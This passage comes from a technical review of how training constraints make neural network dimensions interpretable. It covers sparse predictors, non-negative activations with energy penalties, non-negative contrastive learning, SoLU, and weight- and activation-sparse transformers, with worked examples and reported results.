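where Wⱼ contains all the weights on dimension j. They then adjust the encoder so that these predictors become more accurate. Each update has to account for how the best predictors would change with the encoder, which makes training more complicated than for a normal classifier.

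The experiments tested this on Shapes3D with tasks generated from random sparse weights. For suitable values of λ, the MCC was high even when the concepts were strongly correlated. An alternative that trained with squared weights and then applied linear ICA did much worse under strong correlation.

λ is difficult to choose without knowing the true concepts. An unrestricted predictor is equally accurate for every invertible linear mixture of them, so accuracy on new data can't show which encoder gives each concept its own dimension. Lachapelle and colleagues left this problem open. On miniImageNet, a benchmark of small photographs, the predictors could leave out about 30% of the dimensions without losing accuracy. The concepts behind those photographs are unknown, so this doesn't show that the remaining dimensions matched single concepts more closely.

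A code with one concept per dimension can also make new tasks easier to learn. In a simulation where each task used 5% of the concepts, sparse predictors trained on very few examples generalised better from this code than from a linear mixture of its dimensions. The advantage disappeared as the number of examples grew.

### Linearly readable is not axis-aligned

Other researchers train on many tasks without requiring sparse predictors. Johnston and Fusi (2023) reported that "abstract" representations emerge naturally in networks trained this way. A representation is abstract if a readout trained under some conditions also works under others. For example, a readout for positivity trained only on formal sentences should also work on informal ones. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) reports related results for recurrent networks, which process their inputs one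 step at a time.

The rotated code passes this test perfectly, because the same readout recovers a for every value of b. Neuroscientists often call such a representation disentangled, but it doesn't meet the strict definition, which requires one concept per dimension.

*On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (2021) compared networks trained on one task with networks that shared layers across several. On synthetic datasets, training on several tasks seemed to encourage disentanglement but did not guarantee it. Lachapelle and colleagues' theory suggests why the result could vary. Without sparse predictors, the tasks determine the concepts only up to a linear mixture, so something else has to determine whether each concept gets its own dimension.

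### What ordinary pretraining supplies

Pretraining plausibly meets some of the conditions for linear recovery. Next-token prediction is classification with tokens as the classes, and a vocabulary usually has many more tokens than a layer has dimensions. As Lachapelle and colleagues note, Roeder and colleagues had already proved a linear result for classifiers, contrastive models and language models, but it only relates two trained networks to each other. Showing that either network is a linear function of the true concepts requires further assumptions, such as Reizinger and colleagues' round clouds.

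ImageNet's thousand classes give at most 999 independent log-odds, so they can constrain at most 999 of the 2,048 dimensions in a ResNet50's last hidden layer.

The conditions for fixing the axes are harder to meet. Large text collections contain contexts, such as language, source and date, but next-token training has no prior that makes concepts independent within them. Most predictions may well depend on only a few concepts, but the usual loss doesn't reward a readout for using few dimensions. Video contains useful pairs, but a contrastive loss that uses dot products doesn't use the information those pairs contain about the axes.

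A 2025 test on language models by Mueller and colleagues is consistent with this. Each linear probe detected its own concept accurately and performed at chance on the others, so the concepts were linearly readable. The SAEs also recovered the concepts up to a linear map, but not up to reordering, since their low completeness scores indicate that each concept was spread over several features.

Superposition is another obstacle, because all these theorems assume that the representation has enough dimensions for every concept. Reizinger and colleagues suggest that their theory may help explain superposition, but it assumes that the network has as many dimensions as there are concepts to recover.

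## Non-negative activations and the cost of activity

A training objective can also determine the axes without pairs, contexts or labels, by restricting the activations. The methods in this section keep every activation at zero or above, and some also penalise large activations. Both ideas come from the brain, where firing rates can't be negative and every spike uses energy. Together they can raise the training loss when one neuron carries two unrelated concepts.

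### Why a mixed neuron costs more

In the earlier example of positive and formal sentences, a and b are independent and each equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. A neuron's activation can't go below zero, so a neuron that stores a has to add a constant, called a bias. The bias that keeps activity lowest is 1, which gives z₁ = a + 1, and likewise z₂ = b + 1 for the neuron that stores b.

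The energy of a code is the average sum of its squared activities. Each neuron contributes its variance plus its squared mean. Here that is ⅓ + 1 per neuron, so the energy for the two neurons is 8/3, or about 2.67.

Now let both neurons mix the concepts:

z₁ = 0.8a − 0.6b + 1.4 and z₂ = 0.6a + 0.8b + 1.4

The squared weights in each neuron sum to 1, so each variance is still ⅓. But 0.8a − 0.6b falls to −1.4 when a is −1 and b is 1, so the neuron needs a bias of 1.4 instead of 1. The second neuron needs the same bias, and the total energy rises to about 4.59. The 45-degree rotation needs a bias of 1.41 per neuron, which brings the total energy to 4.67.

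Whittington and colleagues proved this for any number of neurons and independent concepts. Suppose each concept has mean 0 and variance σ² and ranges from −r to r. Let Mⱼₖ be the weight of neuron j on concept k, and let C be the total variance of the neurons. With the smallest possible biases, the energy is

(1 + r²/σ²)C + r² Σⱼ Σₖ≠ₗ |Mⱼₖ||Mⱼₗ|

The first term is the same for every linear code with total variance C. The second is zero only if no neuron has weight on two concepts. In the example, the first term is 8/3, and the second is 1.92 for the mixed code.

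This theorem rules out mixing, but it doesn't require the network to represent every concept. A single neuron that stores a and ignores b also reaches the minimum, because only the total variance is fixed. The concepts must also have a limited range. A normally distributed concept has no lowest value, so no finite bias would keep its neuron non-negative.

### The corrected theorem

A second theorem prevents the network from dropping concepts by making it reproduce its data. The network receives a linear mixture x = De, where e is the list of concepts, and a linear readout must recover x exactly from the neurons, as x = Wz + c for some constant c. The theorem keeps the earlier assumptions about the concepts and adds four conditions:

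- The columns of D are perpendicular and have equal lengths.
- The activities z are a linear function of the concepts, plus a bias.
- The squared readout weights in W add up to a fixed total.
- No activity is negative.

In the lowest-energy codes of this kind, each neuron represents at most one concept, and every concept has at least one neuron. The theorem still allows several neurons to represent the same concept. The first condition holds approximately for a random mixture with many more observed numbers than concepts.

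The version published in 2023 omitted the second condition and required only that the sum of the squared readout weights be finite. Under that requirement the energy has no minimum, because halving every activity and doubling every readout weight leaves the output unchanged but cuts the energy to a quarter, and repeating this step always lowers the energy further. Jacob Zavatone-Veth spotted the error, and Whittington and colleagues corrected it in the latest version.

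The missing assumption of linearity is more serious, because the theorem is false without it. The correction includes a counterexample with two concepts and four neurons. In terms of the rotated coordinates h₁ = (a + b)/√2 and h₂ = (a − b)/√2, the neurons are

max(0, h₁), max(0, −h₁), max(0, h₂) and max(0, −h₂)

Subtracting the second neuron from the first gives h₁, and subtracting the fourth from the third gives h₂, so a linear readout can recover both concepts. No neuron needs a bias, and the energy is the average of h₁² + h₂², which is 2/3. Every neuron in this code mixes a and b, but the code uses half the energy of the best linear code, whose energy is 4/3 with the same total of squared readout weights.

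Splitting the original coordinates in the same way also gives an energy of 2/3, because a rotation doesn't change a² + b². Whittington and colleagues prove that no non-negative code with these readout weights can have a lower energy. The clean code and the mixed one therefore both reach the minimum, so the energy penalty no longer favours the original axes. ReLU networks can compute such splits, so the evidence that these constraints separate concepts in those networks is experimental.

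### Every constraint matters

Whittington and colleagues first trained a linear network with 188 hidden neurons on mixtures of six independent concepts. They penalised negative activities, squared activities and squared weights. With all three penalties, each concept got its own group of neurons. Removing any one penalty left neurons that mixed concepts. The weight penalty is necessary because the network could otherwise shrink its activities and compensate with larger weights. Linear and nonlinear autoencoders also needed all the constraints to separate the concepts.

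In a ReLU network with five hidden layers, every layer separated the concepts when the inputs were linear mixtures. When the researchers cubed the inputs, only the later layers separated the concepts. This fits the linear theory, since the early layers first have to undo the cubing. The result also suggests that explanations based on single neurons would work better near the output than near the input.

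A sparsity penalty, which is a penalty on the sum of absolute activities, failed to separate the concepts at any strength tried, because mixing concepts can lower the penalty. In the two-concept example, |a| and |b| each average ½ in the original code without biases, for a total of 1. In the rotated code, which mixes the two concepts, the total is about 0.94.

This changes if the concepts are often absent. Suppose a and b are each zero for some share of sentences and otherwise spread evenly between −1 and 1. When only a is present, the rotated code has 1.41 times as much total activity as the original. Once each concept is absent more than about 12% of the time, the original code has less total activity on average. So the failure for dense concepts doesn't count against sparse autoencoders, which rely on most concepts being absent from most inputs.

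Whittington and colleagues found the same contrast with categories when only one is present at a time. They proved that the non-negative code with the lowest activity penalty gives each neuron at most one category. In an experiment with six categories, a sparsity penalty had the same effect.

Whittington and colleagues also tested their constraints in a VAE on the Shapes3D scenes. They put a ReLU on the means of the latents and penalised the weights of the decoder's dense layers. They didn't add an activity penalty because the VAE's loss already limits activity. Stronger weight penalties raised the mutual information gap (MIG), generally above that of any β-VAE they trained, while reconstructions stayed accurate. Adding just a ReLU to a β-VAE also raised its MIG. A high MIG is a little surprising, since the score penalises having several neurons code for the same concept, which the theory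 allows. They suggest that training may favour fewer neurons per concept because that leaves fewer weights to align.

### Which combinations occur in the data

The first theorems assume that concepts are independent, which is rarely true in real data. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) found that whether each concept gets its own dimension depends less on independence than on whether concepts reach their extreme values together.

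A neuron that stores a + b, where a and b are uncorrelated, needs a bias of 2 to stay non-negative if some sentence is as negative and as informal as possible, because a + b is then −2. Its squared bias is 4, while separate neurons for a and b need biases of 1 each, whose squares add up to 2. If the data contain no such sentence and a + b never falls below −1.2, the mixed neuron's squared bias is only 1.44, which is less than the total of 2 for separate neurons. The two totals are equal when the lowest value of a + b is about −1.41.

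Correlations enter the full condition. Let a and b have mean 0, and choose their signs so that neither minimum is further from zero than the maximum. The cheapest linear code separates them if and only if, for all non-zero weights w₁ and w₂,

(min(w₁a + w₂b))² + 2w₁w₂ cov(a, b) > (w₁ min a)² + (w₂ min b)²

If both concepts range from −1 to 1 and all four extreme combinations occur, the first term is (|w₁| + |w₂|)². The inequality then holds for any correlation except a perfect one. In the earlier example, principal component analysis mixed cows and grass because they were strongly correlated. The energy penalty would keep them separate as long as some photographs showed cows without grass, some grass without cows, some both and some neither.

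A single input can therefore determine whether the best code is separate or mixed. Dorrell and colleagues built a dataset for which the best code was separate, then removed one point and got a mixed code. This sensitivity comes partly from requiring perfect reconstruction. When they allowed some reconstruction error in exchange for lower energy use, the network ignored very rare combinations.

The same pattern appeared in nonlinear networks, including an autoencoder for realistic images. Removing extreme combinations from the data caused far more mixing than adding correlations that kept those combinations, even when the statistical dependence was equally strong. In another test, recurrent networks tracked position and distance from a reward. Separate neurons represented the two quantities while at least some rooms had randomly placed rewards, but individual neurons mixed them once every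 room had its rewards in one of two fixed places.

Dorrell and colleagues also showed how a neuron that represents one concept can appear to represent several. They trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron represented just one object. To someone who knew about only two of the objects, the neurons for the third appeared to respond to both. Anyone who labels neurons from an incomplete list of concepts could make the same mistake.

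The theory so far requires concepts to enter the data in perpendicular directions. In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) derived a necessary and sufficient condition for concepts to separate that applies to any linear mixture from which all the concepts can be recovered. If two concepts affect the data in similar ways, the weight penalty makes their codes more similar. This can mix concepts that would otherwise separate, although in some cases it has the opposite effect.

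*Convex Efficient Coding* also finds that dense variables, but not sparse ones, are best split between two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative values, as in the counterexample above. This may explain why the retina uses such pairs and the cortex, whose code is sparser, does not. These results describe the best possible code but don't give a practical way to compute it, because the underlying optimisation problem is NP-hard.

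### Non-negative contrastive learning

Contrastive learning can use the same constraint without an energy penalty. Wang and colleagues, who gave the short proof that ordinary contrastive losses ignore rotations, proposed adding a ReLU to the network's output. Their theory uses the spectral contrastive loss,

−2 E[f(x)·f(x₊)] + E[(f(x)·f(x⁻))²], with f(x) ≥ 0 in every coordinate

where x₊ is another altered copy of the same picture and x⁻ is an unrelated picture. The second term is smallest when unrelated pictures have a similarity of zero.

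Suppose one picture has the representation (1, 0) and another has (0, 1). Rotating both representations by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), but a ReLU can't output −0.71. Every other rotation or reflection of the two representations also makes some coordinate negative, except the reflection that swaps the axes.

The non-negativity constraint also makes representations sparse. Without it, two pictures with activations (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a dot product of zero because the products of their coordinates, 1 and −1, cancel. Products of non-negative activations can't cancel, so two pictures have zero similarity only if they share no active dimension.

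The guarantee assumes that pictures come from hidden classes, and that the two copies in a pair are independent draws from the same class. If there are as many dimensions as classes, one optimal code sets the dimension for class c to

P(c | x)/√P(c)

which is the probability that the picture belongs to the class, divided by the square root of how common the class is. This code is unique, except for the order of its dimensions, if every class has at least one picture that belongs to it with certainty. The proof uses the fact that each such picture lies on one axis. Any other optimal code must be a rotation or reflection of this one. To keep all these pictures non-negative, the matrix of that transformation can't have negative entries, and the only such matrices just reorder the axes.

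The classes in this theorem can be combinations of concepts rather than single concepts. In the earlier example of four colours and four shapes, if the altered copies always keep both properties, the hidden classes are the sixteen combinations, and the ideal code is local, with a dimension for "red square" but none for "red". That may partly explain why non-negativity raised the MIG on dSprites only from 0.037 to 0.065. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that the standard ways of altering photographs don't suit these simple shapes.

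The effect was much clearer on photographs. About 90% of the dimensions were zero for any one picture, compared with almost none in the ordinary networks described earlier. When Wang and colleagues drew pairs from the ten labelled classes of CIFAR-10, most of the activity fell in ten dimensions, as the theory predicts. With ordinary pairs, the fewest dimensions any picture activated was two. They consider this close enough to the condition that every class has an unambiguous picture.

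During training, some dimensions became zero for every picture, including 86 of 512 in one network. A ReLU's gradient is zero for negative inputs, so training can't make these dimensions active again. The researchers kept the ReLU's output but used the gradient of GELU, a smoother function that also responds to negative inputs. This helped on the two CIFAR datasets, but a plain ReLU worked better on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes.

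The next table compares the two methods on ImageNet-100. Retrieval measures how well the ten nearest pictures match, and separation measures how much information a dimension adds about the picture beyond what the others provide.

| Test on ImageNet-100 | Ordinary | Non-negative |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readout, all 2,048 dimensions | 66.8% | 68.9% |
| Linear readout, 512 most active dimensions | 66.5% | 68.9% |
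| Linear readout, 512 random dimensions | 66.2% | 64.3% |
| Retrieval, all dimensions | 10.9 | 14.2 |
| Retrieval, 512 most active dimensions | 10.2 | 14.2 |
| Separation, top 100 dimensions | 0.69 | 3.87 |
| Separation, all dimensions | 0.47 | 0.48 |

A random quarter of the ordinary network's dimensions did almost as well as the whole layer, showing the redundancy described earlier. In the non-negative network, it mattered which quarter the researchers kept, so the useful information was less evenly spread. But the separation score improved only for the best dimensions. The two networks' average scores across all dimensions were nearly equal, so many dimensions in the non-negative network must add little of their own. Some could be copies, which score zero on this test.

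Non-negative training didn't reduce accuracy. Contrastive networks usually end in a small extra network, the projector, which people discard after training. A linear readout from the layer before the projector reached 69.4% accuracy with non-negative training and 68.7% without it. Fine-tuning the whole network gave 79.2% with it and 77.3% without it. Neither comparison uses the non-negative dimensions themselves, so the figures in the table are the relevant ones for anyone who wants both accuracy and readable dimensions.

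A sparsity penalty again did worse than the ReLU. On CIFAR-10 with the spectral loss, the penalty made only 0.03% of coordinates zero, compared with 70% for the ReLU. It also lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 87.2%, while the ReLU raised it to 88.6%. Counting zeros favours the ReLU, however, because the ReLU outputs exact zeros, whereas a penalty may only make activities small.

### Backgrounds shared by many pictures

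Cui, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning*, argue that common backgrounds still cause conflicting updates to the same dimension. The loss strengthens the dimension for sky because two copies of a bird picture both show blue sky, but it also weakens that dimension because an unrelated picture of a plane may show the same sky. In non-negative networks, the dimensions that were active most often also had the most variable gradients and the least consistent meanings.

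BayesNCL adds a small network that switches each dimension on or off for each picture, and a penalty for each dimension left on. According to the paper's analysis, the benefit of keeping a feature that appears in a share π of pictures is proportional to π(1 − π). This benefit is small both for features that appear in almost every picture, such as sky, and for those that appear in almost none, so the method could discard rare concepts too.

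Semantic consistency is high when the pictures that activate a dimension come from a single class. On ImageNet-100, the scores were 1.0 for ordinary contrastive learning, 14.9 for the non-negative version and 36.1 for BayesNCL. In a larger network, a ResNet-50, they were 1.0, 6.4 and 13.4. BayesNCL took about 13% longer to train on ImageNet-100 than the non-negative version, and its linear readouts were slightly more accurate, at 70.4% against 69.6%.

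The measure behind these scores counts any non-zero activity, so with 100 classes, an ordinary dimension that is non-zero for every picture would score about 1 whatever it represents. A dimension that responded perfectly to "blue sky" would also score badly, since many classes share that background. The measure therefore rewards dimensions that represent classes, and BayesNCL's gain comes partly from switching off concepts that several classes share. The representation as a whole still contained background information, since a linear readout identified the background of bird pictures 93.4% of the time, about as often as with the non-negative version.

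### A larger test on pictures and text

In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) applied non-negativity to a much larger model, trained on 2.2 billion picture-caption pairs. They added a ReLU to the final layer of CLIP and made that layer 72 times wider, with 55,296 dimensions. In smaller experiments, the ReLU lowered accuracy unless they also widened the layer. That is plausible, because non-negative representations can be completely dissimilar only if they use different dimensions. The ReLU also gave better accuracy than a sparsity penalty or a rule that kept only the 512 most active dimensions. Those methods cut activity sharply from the start of training, while the ReLU let sparsity develop gradually.

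They trained two large versions, with 0.66% and 0.47% of dimensions active.

| Test | Ordinary CLIP | 0.66% active | 0.47% active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification without further training, average of six datasets | 75.1% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| Finding the right picture for a caption | 45.5% | 43.7% | 41.8% |
| Finding the right caption for a picture | 62.7% | 59.9% | 57.0% |

Sparsity did not reduce average classification performance, but it made retrieval worse. Qin and colleagues suspect that the sparse models concentrate on the main subject of a picture, whereas captions often mention several subjects. If so, the sparse models have cleaner dimensions but leave out some concepts.

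To test interpretability, they used the original CLIP model to measure the similarity among pictures that activate each dimension. On ImageNet, the sparser version scored 0.56, compared with 0.52 for each of two existing sparse autoencoders and 0.49 for the dataset as a whole. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because other researchers had trained those autoencoders on existing CLIP models. The score also doesn't detect duplicate dimensions or concepts divided among several dimensions. Even the sparser version had about 344 active dimensions per ImageNet picture, so explaining one output would still require a way to choose among them.

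## Sparse weights and sparse activations in language models

Most concepts in language are absent from almost every sentence, so a sparsity penalty can help separate them, though it fails for concepts that are almost always present. Suppose a layer represents 1,000 concepts, and each is present for 1% of tokens, so about ten are present at once. About ten neurons are active at a time if every concept has its own neuron, but up to 200 are active if every concept is spread over 20 neurons. A training rule that allows only ten active neurons favours giving each concept its own neuron.

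A rule that keeps few neurons active does less to prevent mixing. If two concepts never occur together, one neuron can carry both without raising the number of active neurons. Later layers then need some other way to tell the two apart, so a network with an unused neuron will usually do better by giving one of the concepts that neuron. This is why most attempts to make activations sparse also make the layers wider.

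### Negative biases in a toy model

*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) describes an early test on a small network. The test used 512 concepts, each present in one of every 64 inputs, so each input contained eight on average. A fixed random matrix compressed the concepts' values into 64 numbers. The network had to recover all the values from these numbers using one hidden layer, which had 1,024 ReLU neurons in the main runs.

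To measure mixing, they switched on one concept at a time and divided each neuron's largest response by the sum of its responses to all the concepts. They counted a neuron as monosemantic (responding to a single concept) if this ratio exceeded 0.999. Models trained with different learning rates reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 concepts had exactly one such neuron, five had two, and the other four had neurons that came close to the threshold.

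The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, while the mixed ones had positive biases. A negative bias removes interference from other concepts before the ReLU, as in the earlier pentagon example.

Jermyn and colleagues used this to steer training. They started the biases at about −1, low enough that no neuron fired and the gradient was zero. A small weight decay on the biases slowly moved them towards zero until some neurons fired and training could begin. The researchers switched off the decay for the second half of training. Models at every learning rate ended up with mostly monosemantic neurons and a slightly lower loss.

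So aligning the neurons did not increase the loss here, but it did require more neurons than concepts. When the researchers tried to save computation by making the wide model sparse in a simple way, the loss rose considerably. Mixing and spreading both fell sharply but did not disappear. About 64 neurons stayed thoroughly mixed, responding to most concepts at once and mainly adjusting how confident the model is in its output.

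The result also depends on the concepts being rare. Once each concept appears in one of every eight inputs, a typical input contains 64 concepts, which matches the number of values in the compressed list, and mixing increases. On a harder task that required recovering the absolute values of differences between concepts, negative starting biases helped reliably only with a high learning rate or weaker weight decay.

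### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to get the same effect in full language models at Anthropic by replacing the neurons' activation function with

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

The activation function directly penalises spreading a concept across neurons, because it multiplies each neuron's input by a share that depends on how large that input is compared with the others. The input (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), so a concept on one neuron passes through almost unchanged. The input (2, 2, 2, 2) has the same length but shrinks to a quarter of it, becoming (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

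On its own, this change made models perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Adding a layer normalisation step after the new function removed this loss, and models of up to 50 billion parameters then performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

Some of the researchers looked at text that strongly activated a neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron and marked it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%.

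The normalisation step partly undoes the penalty on spreading, because it rescales its input to a standard size and so enlarges the patterns that SoLU has just shrunk. The denominator in the SoLU formula therefore has no effect on the model's output. Elhage and colleagues looked for signs of this in a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", by sorting about a thousand examples of its activity before and after normalisation. Weak activations were much more often unrelated to either word after normalisation than before, though the sorting wasn't blind.

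SoLU seems to have moved some concepts onto single neurons and left others spread over small activations, where they are easier to overlook. The interpretability test couldn't detect this because it used only strong activations. Elhage and colleagues later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about the test, especially for judging designs that try to make strong activations clear. The rise from 35% to 60% is therefore evidence of less mixing of concepts among a neuron's strongest activations, but perhaps not of anything more.

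### Training with most weights at zero

Another option is to limit the number of connections between neurons by keeping most weights at zero. A neuron needs one weight to read a concept stored in one dimension of the residual stream, but 20 weights to read a concept spread over 20 dimensions. If 50 neurons read the concept, they need 50 weights in the first case and 1,000 in the second. A tight limit also gives the residual stream a privileged basis, because rotating the stream would make most of the zero weights non-zero.

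In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models at OpenAI with most weights set to zero. After each optimiser step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and zeroed the rest. Over the first half of training, they gradually reduced the number they kept, from all the weights to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The optimiser still updated the zeroed weights, so a weight could become nonzero again if its update was large enough. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at each point in the network.

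The models learned from Python code. For the tests, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. They found the circuit for each task as follows:

1. Attach an on-off switch to every node, which can be a neuron, an attention channel, or a dimension of the residual stream where a block reads or writes it.
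2. Fix any node that is switched off at its average activation over the training data.
3. Train the switches to minimise the loss on the task plus a charge for every node left on.
4. Keep the smallest circuit that reaches a set loss.

At the same loss on general Python code, the sparse models had circuits about 16 times smaller than those of dense models. Removing just the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, which means the remaining nodes couldn't make up for it, unlike those in Ye's sorting models.

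The factor of 16 probably overstates how much more dense models spread concepts across dimensions. Gao and colleagues mainly measure a circuit's size by counting its connections, and two groups of ten nodes can have 100 connections between them in a dense model but far fewer in a sparse one. The nodes also include residual stream dimensions, which individually mean little in a dense model. Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons in ordinary models are about as sparse a basis as SAE features, so a comparison restricted to neurons might give a smaller factor.

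### Circuits that a person can follow

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP block, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. That value determines which closing mark the model predicts.

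Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the preceding text, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. If this account is right, the model should make mistakes on long lists, because the same number of opening brackets produces a lower average over a longer text. Gao and colleagues tested this on the complete model, and it did fail on long nested lists. This correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

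The circuits for harder tasks were less clean. Concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, although much less than in dense models. Only some nodes had a single meaning across all the training data. Weight sparsity seems to reduce both spreading and mixing, but Gao and colleagues suggest that a small amount of superposition might be useful enough for a model to keep.

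Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros prevent them from doing this efficiently. On an Nvidia H100, the circuits that multiply dense blocks are about 16 times faster than the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce frontier models.

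The blog post *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* argues that the main attraction of weight sparsity is the guarantee that interactions inside the model are sparse, and treats the need to train a new model as a drawback. To avoid that drawback, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on predicting a colon, and both results are preliminary.

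### Small circuits can misdescribe the model

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, predicting a question mark or a full stop, only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was less than on the other two.

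Drori then tested whether the search could find circuits for behaviour that the model doesn't have. In the real task, the model completes a sentence with "he" or "she" to match a name. In a nonsense version, the right answer was "is" for male names and "when" for female ones. The search still found a circuit with more than 95% accuracy. This circuit used about 30 nodes, compared with about ten for the real task.

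The search also changed what some nodes do. In one circuit, a node was negative for female names, but in the full model the same node was positive for male names. Another circuit lost an attention pattern that the full model used to find the name.

The most serious failure was on new inputs. The task was to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that *doesn't* match the second person. When both people had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong and would have misled anyone who used them to understand how the model chooses pronouns.

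Drori set the switched-off nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Using zero gave smaller circuits. Using averages might have given more faithful ones, but the circuit for matching a pronoun would have needed about 100 nodes. Drori concludes that the search method is flawed, and leaves open whether sparse training is a good idea. That seems right, but the factor of 16 also came from this search, so it needs checking with a better method. One commenter on the post suggested switching off random or deliberately difficult subsets of the unused nodes, which would make it harder for a search to find circuits that work only because errors happen to cancel.

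### Explaining single weights

A sparse model has so few connections that researchers can examine them one at a time, without first choosing a task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight to zero and found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then proposed 100 short rules in code for those places, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".

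A good rule should be true where the weight matters and false elsewhere. Let L₀ be the intact model's loss, L₋ the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and L_f the loss with the weight restored only where rule f holds. Then

recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀)/(L₋ − L₀)

If removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010, and restoring it where the rule holds leaves an increase of 0.0001, the recovery is 0.9. The inverse is the same quantity calculated with the weight restored only where the rule does *not* hold. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule has a recovery of at least 0.75 and an inverse of at most 0.25. The rule must also hold for no more than half of the text, because otherwise a rule that always holds would perfectly explain any weight.

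Rules can fit one text by luck, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested them again on new text. The last column counts only weights whose rules worked reliably over ten new samples.

| Model | Original text | One new sample | Reliable over ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
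| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training data. The share of reliably interpretable weights was about six times as high in the sparse model as in the other. But at least 85% of the non-zero weights in each of the two sparse models had no reliable explanation. Some of these weights may have an explanation that a rule about nearby words can't express, such as whether a phrase refers to a person. Changing the language model that wrote the rules shifted the shares by up to about 30 percentage points, but the four models kept the same order.

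These figures mainly concern mixing, because a weight with one good rule has one function. The study also provides some evidence about spreading. Dense models contained hardly any weights whose removal noticeably raised the loss. Sparse models had a fair number, and about a quarter of those were reliably interpretable. Part of the difference in number is unavoidable, since each weight has to do more when there are fewer of them.

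Single weights can also show distinctions that are hard to see in a neuron's activity. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers and looks like a simple digit detector. It has nine non-zero input weights, and the rules for these weights pick out different cases, including numbers with one, two and three digits. Whether this neuron counts as mixed depends on whether "number" is one concept or several.

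### Eight active neurons out of 8,192

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited activations instead of weights. Their model has five layers and learned from short children's stories. In each layer, the MLP block computes

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

where TopK keeps the eight largest activations and sets the others to zero. A TopK SAE applies the same rule to a finished model, but here the rule is part of the model, so nothing is lost in reconstruction. Each block has 8,192 neurons, and its output is a sum of eight known vectors, one for each active neuron.

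The test for mixing used 100 random neurons. A language model described each neuron from the text that activated it most, then used the description to predict whether each of 20 new examples would activate it. Ten of the examples activated the neuron, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 8,192 | 0.866 |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Dense, same loss | 1,024 | 0.605 |

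Width alone therefore accounts for only a small part of the improvement. The researchers also examined 20 random neurons by hand and found a recognisable concept for each, such as loud noises, dizziness, or the moral at the end of a story. The test is still biased towards strong activations because the descriptions come from a neuron's top examples and the new examples are more likely to include strong activations than weak ones.

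The main drawback, also shown in the table, is that the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer to match the dense model's loss. Beyond a certain point, extra sparsity requires less added width. From 35 models of different widths and sparsities, Korznikov and colleagues estimate that going from 64 active neurons to eight requires a layer only about 2.3 times wider. But in very wide and sparse layers, many neurons hardly ever fire, including almost 23% of those in the widest model with eight active neurons.

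Circuits provide evidence about how widely concepts are spread across neurons. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. Keeping 11 neurons and setting the rest to zero preserved about 95% of this probability. Some of the 11 respond to particular words, such as "something", one responds to a character's hunger, and others respond to verbs that might follow. Setting only those 11 to zero left about 20% of the probability, while removing 11 random neurons had almost no effect.

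Over 16 such prompts, the median circuit had 12 neurons, and one prompt needed more than 50. The model didn't always rely on the neurons in a small circuit. Three neurons were enough to predict "mirror" after "She brushed her hair and looked in the", but the word kept about 90% of its probability when they were removed, so other neurons must be able to produce it too. The search for each circuit also adds neurons until the circuit works on one prompt, which makes the results vulnerable to the errors that Drori found.

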